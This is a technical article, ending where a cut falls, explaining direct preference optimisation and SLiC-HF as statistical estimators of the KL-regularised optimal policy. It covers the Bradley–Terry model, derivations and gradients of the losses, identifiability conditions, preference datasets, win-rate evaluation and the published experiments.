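# Direct preference optimisation and its variants: estimating the optimal policy from preference data

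## Preference data and the policy to be estimated

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person (or another model) preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure that trains a separate model of people's preferences and then runs a reinforcement-learning loop against it. DPO fits the language model to the comparisons with a single classification loss. From late 2023, it became a standard step in training open-source models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, two model families from late 2025, among the more recent models trained with DPO, but considers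 it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

One can also read DPO as a statistical estimator. Its target is a policy that depends on an unobserved reward, and its data are the comparisons. The estimation error is the gap between the target and the policy that training produces. This error can come from the loss, the labels, the source of the pairs, the limits of the model, or responses absent from the data. Judging any of these requires an exact statement of the target.

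### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call a model that assigns probabilities to responses in this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

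Preference training usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a language model that developers have trained to imitate good example responses. A frozen copy of the SFT model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the policy in training is meant to stay near it.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. So instead of a score, the typical record is a preference pair, with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

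### The method that DPO replaced

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of RLHF. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts with example responses for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked model outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

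To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

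Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does not matter for estimating the target policy, because adding the constant does not change that policy either.

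The assumption is stronger than it looks. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778. Real preferences need not obey this rule. The best check among the early RLHF papers is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which compared its reward models' score differences with how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. The logistic curve fitted very well for models trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly less well for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. This is only partly reassuring, because the curve can fit on average across thousands of prompts while many individual triples break the rule.

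Given the assumption, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from the SFT model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and minimised the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))

over the human comparisons, where r_φ is the reward model. In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that scored well. This is expensive. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, count four models in the process: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts future reward. The policy must also keep generating text throughout training.

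### The target policy

Left to maximise reward alone, the policy would drift far from ordinary text. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that are improbable under π_ref. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

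(average of r(x,y) over responses drawn from π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

with β > 0 setting the price of moving away from the reference policy.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Only the second reason depends on the reward model being imperfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in summarisation or translation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty and because a model's single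 most likely output is often poor. On this view, β is part of the definition of the target and would remain even if the reward were known exactly.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The optimal policy takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divides by Z(x), called the partition function, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for each prompt, into

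β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(x,y)/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for whole agent trajectories. The proof allows π to be any distribution, but Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent π*.

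A case with three possible responses shows the formula at work. Suppose A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. Then

Z = 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.3 × e¹ + 0.2 × e² ≈ 0.50 + 0.82 + 1.48 ≈ 2.79

Dividing each term by Z gives π* ≈ (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). C was the least likely response under the reference policy and is now the most likely, though A and B together still have almost half the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers C to B with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. Average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03, which equals log Z, as expected from the proof. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61. Its objective would be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 for the reference policy.

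Changing β moves the target itself:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. As β goes to infinity, π* becomes the reference policy. Liu and colleagues consider a small β suitable when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one suitable when the reward model is doubtful.

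Z(x) is easy to compute with three possible responses but infeasible to compute for a language model. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and summaries of up to 75 tokens, which allows more than 10³⁵² full-length strings. Z(x) includes a term for each of them and must be recomputed for every prompt. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be approximated by sampling. Ziegler and colleagues used a related method on a task with a known reward: they drew a large number of continuations and reweighted them to estimate how much reward the optimal policy would earn. At larger KL divergences, they could not draw enough samples. When β is small, a few rare, high-reward responses dominate the average, and most samples miss them. DPO avoids computing Z(x) by using a loss in which it cancels.

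### The datasets

Three preference datasets are often used to test DPO and its variants. Reddit TL;DR consists of forum posts with competing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons, and Liu and colleagues use a version with about 93,000. Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") contains about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies from a language model, one of which a crowdworker preferred. To build UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score them instead of people.

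The labels differ in quality. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on TL;DR but only about 63% of the time on HH. Bai and colleagues also dropped every comparison where the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, so the HH labels probably overstate how decisive the crowdworkers were. The responses also often come from models other than the reference policy. For HH, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred replies.

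### Win rates

None of these datasets contains the true reward, so nobody can compute how far a trained policy falls short of π*. In one controlled task, writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to define the true reward, which let them plot reward against KL divergence. For the other tasks they reported a win rate, as most of the field does. This is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. The judge was GPT-4, and the baseline was the human-written summary for TL;DR and the preferred reply in the test set for HH.

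Zhang and Ranganath give a theoretical reason to evaluate models by win rate. They require an evaluation to increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, including win rates computed after an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Average reward counts as such a win rate when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Accuracy at ranking stored pairs of responses fails the second condition, because the model might almost never produce those responses.

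However, a win rate leaves out the KL penalty. In the three-response example, π* beats the reference policy 63% of the time, while the policy that always answers C beats it 76% of the time but scores far worse on the objective. The policy with the highest win rate is therefore not necessarily the best estimate of π*, and a fair comparison between methods also needs the KL divergence.

Judges have biases, including one towards length. Stiennon and colleagues found that people's preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points once they controlled for length, to roughly 65% for the largest model. GPT-4 prefers longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, at least with a simple prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67%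 to 70%, against 65%). But people preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time, while GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred it 47% of the time, which would have favoured PPO. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary 54% of the time.

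## How DPO estimates the optimal policy from preference pairs

In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π* to write the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy to the preference labels as if it were a reward model.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for π*, rearranged as before to give the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

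The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities of two particular responses, which a language model can compute easily.

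In the three-response example with β = 1, log(π*/π_ref) is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. Each value is the true reward minus log Z, which is about 1.03. The values for C and B differ by exactly 1, as do their rewards, so the equation gives a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 that a labeller prefers C to B. This matches the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the true rewards.

Since π* is unknown, DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's weights. The implicit reward of a response is

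r̂_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and the margin of a preference pair is r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l). Under the model, σ(margin) is the probability of the label that the person gave. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, so the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is the loss for training a reward model in RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of r_φ. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses, in which Z(x) cancels in the same way.

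Each training step needs two log-probabilities per pair from the policy and two from the reference policy. The policy generates no text during training. Because the reference policy is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

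The DPO loss has no KL term. The reference policy appears only in the log-ratios, and the penalty for moving away from it is built into the assumption that π_θ has the form of an optimal policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO therefore enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. PPO, by contrast, applies the penalty to every batch of responses the policy generates.

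### The gradient

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does. The gradient with respect to θ is −β times the average of

σ(r̂_θ(x,y_l) − r̂_θ(x,y_w)) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A gradient-descent step follows the bracket, which points towards a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the opposite label. The paper's main text states this weight correctly, but its appendix swaps the two responses. Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. Later, a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 and barely affects the update, while a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that the weight is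 the same for every token in a response, so the update does not single out the words that made the response better or worse.

The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without it, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On TL;DR, the resulting model wrote summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated. Without the weight, the gradient pushes down the log-probability of a rejected response just as strongly when the response is already very improbable.

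The weight also explains why DPO can settle on the right margin instead of making it as large as possible. Suppose that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let m be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. A fraction p of the labels push m up with weight σ(−m), and the remaining 1 − p push it down with weight σ(m). The net push is

p σ(−m) − (1 − p) σ(m) = p − σ(m)

It is zero when σ(m) = p, which is when m equals the true difference in reward. For C and B in the example, p ≈ 0.73 and the push vanishes at m = 1. The losses below show the same thing, and also show what happens if every label favours C:

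| Margin of C over B | Average loss, 73% of labels favour C | Average loss, all labels favour C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 1.094 | 0.018 |

When labels are drawn at the true rate, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, but when labels are unanimous, it keeps falling as the margin grows. DPO therefore relies on disagreement among labellers to estimate how large the reward difference is.

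### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference is a function of the prompt alone:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

Since equivalent rewards share the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, DPO needs to recover only the equivalence class.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if β > 0 and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then every equivalence class contains an implicit reward, meaning one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. They also show that each class contains exactly one such reward. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives this reward. In the three-response example, this turns the rewards (0, 1, 2) into (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97), the log-ratios computed earlier. With any other constant, the values π_ref exp(r/β) would not sum to one, as probabilities must.

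So a reward written as a log-ratio can express any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows, as long as the choice of policy is unrestricted. A particular network may not be able to represent the right policy, and a finite dataset may not identify it.

Equivalence with RLHF also does not guarantee that DPO finds π*. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that if the reward-model loss has a minimiser, then DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a similar result, assuming that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and that the resulting optima lie in the policy class. Both results compare two estimates made from the same labels, so if the labels are misleading, the two methods arrive at the same wrong policy.

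### Conditions for recovering π*

DPO converges to π* as the number of labels grows if five conditions hold:

- The Bradley–Terry model is correct, so that some hidden reward accounts for all the preference probabilities.
- The labels are informative: they follow those probabilities, and include enough disagreement to show the size of each reward difference.
- The pairs cover the relevant responses and link them to one another through comparisons.
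- The policy class contains π*, meaning that some setting of the network's weights produces it.
- Training fully minimises the loss.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the loss averaged over all the labels that people might give. For each pair, this average is a constant plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies, so it is smallest when the two agree. If the policy class allows agreement on every compared pair, full minimisation achieves it, and each margin then equals the true difference in reward. Adding these differences along chains of comparisons gives the differences between all the responses, which fixes the reward up to a function of the prompt. By the uniqueness result, π* is the only policy that corresponds to that equivalence class of rewards. *Coverage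 Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states that, under its assumptions, learning the target policy is the same problem as learning the true preference probabilities.

Real preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry condition in at least two ways. Raheja and Pochhi list differences between annotators and cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also cite a result that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the separate groups of annotators who produced them. When no single reward fits the preferences, the loss may still have a minimum, but the policy at that minimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

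The condition on labels has an exact counterpart in the older statistics of paired comparisons. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one item to another whenever a judge has preferred the first at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits Ford with showing in 1957 that a unique, finite estimate exists if and only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. An item that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition because no arrow leads to it, and its estimated reward diverges to infinity.

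Avoiding this can take many labels. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives a conservative bound on the chance that every compared pair has at least one win in each direction. That condition is enough to keep the margins finite if the comparisons connect all the items. In the three-response example, the bound reaches 95% at 38 labels per pair. Preference datasets often have one label per pair, which would always produce infinite margins if each prompt were fitted separately. Training gives finite margins because a single network has to fit many prompts at once and developers stop before the loss reaches its lowest possible value.

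Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if π* gives the preferred response in every training pair a higher probability than the rejected one, but their argument also relies on one-sided labels. They are right that π* may not meet this condition. In the three-response example with β = 10, π* gives A a probability of 0.46 and C only 0.23, although people prefer C to A 88% of the time. But this policy is optimal under the objective when the penalty on leaving the reference policy is high, and RLHF has the same target. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whether or not the condition holds. In their counterexample, raising the preferred response's probability above its value in π* lowers the loss, but the calculation counts labels in only one direction.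 Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels for the same pair go the other way, and including them makes π* the minimum again. The same calculation works with a good reference policy, so the counterexample is better evidence about unanimous labels than about poor reference policies.

Coverage matters because the loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose labellers in the example compare only B and C. The loss then fixes the ratio π(C)/π(B) at about 1.81 but does not constrain the probability of A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 has essentially the same loss as π*, which gives them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Yang and colleagues therefore require the comparisons for each prompt to form a connected graph before they extend a result about pairs to the whole policy. Rafailov and colleagues cite *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency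 of the MLE* (2021) for the consistency of their estimator. That paper also assumes a connected graph, and notes that connection alone does not guarantee that the estimate exists.

Some results make the requirement look less strict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives no probability to a response that the reference policy rules out, so the data need not cover such responses. This helps little in practice, because a language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability. Labellers also don't have to compare every pair. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) considers n items with random comparisons, and proves that the largest estimation error goes to zero if the chance of comparing any two items exceeds log n/n by a logarithmic factor. For large n, it is therefore enough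 to compare each item with a tiny fraction of the others.

Even that is far beyond any preference dataset, which contains only two or perhaps four of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proves that reaching the exact optimum requires infinite preference data. The classical theorems also give each item its own free parameter, whereas a language model shares its weights across all prompts and responses. This sharing lets DPO produce estimates for responses nobody has compared, but the classical theorems do not show that those estimates are correct.

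The condition on the policy class may also fail because weights are shared. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a real network can express only a small subset of possible rewards, so the true reward will typically lie outside that subset. Training may not fully minimise the loss either. The loss is convex in the margins but not in the weights of a neural network, and no theorem guarantees that a normal training run finds the minimum.

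### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. The sentiment task comes closest to measuring estimation error, because its reward is known. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, on IMDb film reviews. They then used the fine-tuned model to sample four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive completion in each pair as preferred.

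They then made 22 training runs across several methods, varying the setting that controls how far each policy can move. For DPO, β ranged from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps they measured average reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with access to the classifier itself. The second comparison is more informative because PPO with the true reward has no reward-estimation error, so its shortfall must come from optimisation. On this task, DPO gained more by avoiding reinforcement learning than it lost by estimating the reward from pairs.

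However, the experiment does not show that DPO recovers π*. The more positive completion was always preferred, and such unanimous labels leave reward differences undetermined. The runs also compared methods with one another rather than with π* at a given β.

For summarisation, all the fine-tuned models started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The preference pairs were the TL;DR comparisons, whose summaries came from a different but similarly trained SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. DPO was also less sensitive to temperature than PPO, whose win rate could fall to that of the base model at high temperatures. Further supervised training on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on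 the SFT model, so the contrast with rejected summaries contributed to DPO's improvement.

Rafailov and colleagues then applied the two summarisation policies to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, even though PPO was trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts that DPO did not use. The gap suggests that DPO's advantage extended beyond Reddit posts.

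The evidence from HH dialogue is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 replies from the supervised model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or exceeded this method with a small fraction of the computation per reply, and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred replies. Best-of-128 is a strong baseline but only a rough stand-in for a well-trained PPO policy, so the experiment doesn't establish how DPO compares with PPO on dialogue.

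GPT-4's judgments were sometimes clearly wrong. When it compared two answers to "what is 7 plus 2", it described the dataset's reply, "11", as accurate and chose it over a DPO reply that gave nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method".

The human study, in which people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, is a useful but small check. The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in science and engineering. They made 272 judgments on about 150 pairs of summaries, so the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points. PPO also seems not to have been an especially strong baseline, since raters preferred the plain SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time.

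No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning, and thought that tuning β more might improve the summarisation results. But Lambert recalls that others took until about the autumn of 2023, some months after the paper appeared, to work out the data and settings that made DPO succeed. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open models released that autumn, then led to much more work on the method.

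## Sequence likelihood calibration: SLiC-HF and its relation to DPO

Like DPO, sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback fits a language model directly to preference pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *SLiC-HF* in May 2023, shortly before the DPO paper appeared. Its loss differs from DPO's, and comparing the two shows which property lets DPO recover π*.

### What calibration means

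A sequence likelihood is the probability π(y|x) that a model gives to a whole response. In statistics, a calibrated model gives probabilities that match observed frequencies. SLiC uses the word in a weaker sense: better responses should have higher likelihoods. (*Cal-DPO*, a later method, uses it for adjusting the implicit reward itself.)

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) introduced sequence likelihood calibration in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. Most datasets for text generation contain one target text per prompt. Supervised training on them teaches a model to give plausible text a high probability, but doesn't compare one plausible text with another. As a result, output quality can fall when a search considers more candidates, because the most probable candidate is often not the best. Developers had compensated with rules that adjust for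 length or block repeated phrases.

The 2022 remedy added another round of training. The fine-tuned model wrote several candidates for each training prompt, and a formula scored each one by its similarity to the target text. A ranking loss then pushed the model to give the more similar candidate in each pair a higher likelihood. On four summarisation datasets, this raised ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the target text, by about 4% on average. SLiC-HF keeps the ranking loss but ranks the candidates by human preference.

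### The SLiC-HF loss

For each preference pair, SLiC-HF minimises

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_target|x)

The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by at least the margin δ. The developer chooses δ and it stays fixed, whereas the margin of a preference pair in DPO changes during training. Zhao and colleagues set δ = 1, so the loss reaches zero when the preferred response is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. Until then, the gradient of the hinge term with respect to the two log-probabilities is constant, and beyond that point it is zero. DPO's gradient shrinks as its margin grows but never reaches zero.

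The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on a target response, with weight λ. The target can be the human-written summary from the fine-tuning data or the best of the model's own samples. This term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF, but doesn't require a second copy of the SFT model in memory. It constrains the model less than a KL penalty because it only raises the probability of particular texts. *AMaPO* (2025) describes the term's purpose as preventing degeneration.

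There is little evidence that the regularisation term matters. In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues improved ROUGE by 3.5% without one, 4.1% with the supervised loss and 4.1% with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues later varied λ from 0 to 500 on TL;DR, and the win rate, as judged by a separate language model, stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. Both experiments used pairs written by the SFT model, which may make the policy less likely to drift.

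### Direct and sample-rank pairs

Zhao and colleagues compared two sources of preference pairs. The direct version trains on the human comparisons unchanged, as DPO does. It needs no auxiliary model, but other models wrote many of the responses, and the SFT model might rarely produce anything like them.

The sample-rank version draws new responses from the SFT model, eight per prompt in the main experiments, and ranks them with a model trained on the human comparisons. The team tried two such models. The reward model takes a single summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", with the probability of "Good" as the score. The ranking model takes two summaries and picks the better one. The ranking model agreed with held-out human labels 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues argue that a ranking model avoids the noise added by turning pairwise judgments into individual scores.

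A ranking model compares responses instead of scoring each one, so SLiC-HF runs the candidates through a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the model compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then compares the two winners. Each comparison eliminates one candidate and yields one training pair, so eight candidates give seven pairs. The overall winner appears in three of those pairs, always as the preferred response, while the four candidates that lose in the first round appear once each. The training data therefore over-represents responses that the model ranks highly.

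### Results on TL;DR

The policy in most of the experiments was T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, and the ranking and reward models were versions of T5 with 11 billion. The ranking model also served as the judge, comparing each policy's summaries with the human-written ones:

| Training | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on preferred summaries from the human comparisons | 31.2 | 51.65% |
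| More SFT, on the best of 8 samples according to the ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The biggest gain came from contrasting good summaries with bad ones. Training on the human comparisons with the SLiC-HF loss raised the win rate by 38 points, while imitating only the preferred summaries from those comparisons raised it by 7. The advantage of sample-rank over direct training is less certain, because it appeared only when the ranking model that selected the training pairs also scored the results.

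Length is a second problem. The human-written summaries averaged 27 words, and every SLiC-HF policy wrote far more. Under direct training the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without settling, whereas sample-rank training did converge. The 41-word figure for direct training comes from a checkpoint the team selected with the ranking model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that direct training suffers because it uses summaries unlike those the SFT model writes. The preferred summaries also seem to be longer than the SFT model's, since training only to imitate them raised the average to 31 words.

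Human raters confirmed the improvement over SFT. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, they chose the summary from sample-rank training 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and the SFT model's 5%.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues used summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from their 6-billion-parameter PPO model, rather than training their own. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when it used the ranking model, and by 56% to 44% when it used the reward model, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries in the first comparison averaged 36.9 words against 33.0 for PPO, and after controlling for length the two methods performed about equally well. The SLiC-HF policy was much smaller than the PPO policy, but it learned from an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, while PPO had used a 6-billion-parameter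 reward model. The result supports little more than the claim that SLiC-HF was competitive with the PPO of the time.

SLiC-HF also needs less memory than PPO because it holds one model in memory during training instead of four. Sample-rank needs roughly as many generated summaries as PPO, about 800,000 compared with a million, but they all come from the same frozen model, so developers can generate them in parallel before training starts.

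### Logistic regression and support vector machines

Liu and colleagues put the two methods in one framework, treating both as classifiers that use the policy's log-probabilities to predict which response in a pair the labeller preferred. In this framework, DPO is a logistic regression with a fixed slope and no intercept. SLiC is almost a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to leave a clear gap on either side of its boundary, with no influence from examples already beyond the gap. SLiC differs from an SVM in its supervised term and tournament, both of which Liu and colleagues drop.

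That leaves the plain hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − γ[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)])

This is the first SLiC-HF term divided by δ, with γ = 1/δ. It contains no reference policy, which is a problem when responses differ in length. A long summary normally has a much lower probability than a short one, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below one. Suppose the SFT model gives a long preferred summary a log-probability of −90 and a short rejected one −60. With δ = 1, the hinge loss stays positive until the long summary's log-probability is 1 higher than the short one's, so the difference between them must shift by 31.

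Liu and colleagues therefore propose the hinge-norm loss, which measures each log-probability relative to the reference policy:

max(0, 1 − γ[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

If γ = β, the quantity after the minus sign is DPO's margin, and hinge-norm differs from DPO only in the shape of the loss. In the example, both responses now start with equal scores, and the required shift is 1/γ regardless of their lengths. Liu and colleagues usually set γ to 0.05, so the shift is 20. In their experiments, hinge-norm performed about as well as DPO's loss. On TL;DR, the plain hinge loss did better according to the reward model used in training but worse according to a separate judge, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

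Later papers often use the name SLiC for hinge-norm, including *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). A result reported for "SLiC" may therefore come from a loss with a reference policy and no supervised term.

### What the hinge loss can estimate

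Hinge-norm and DPO compute the same margin from the same probabilities, but with unlimited data they generally converge to different policies.

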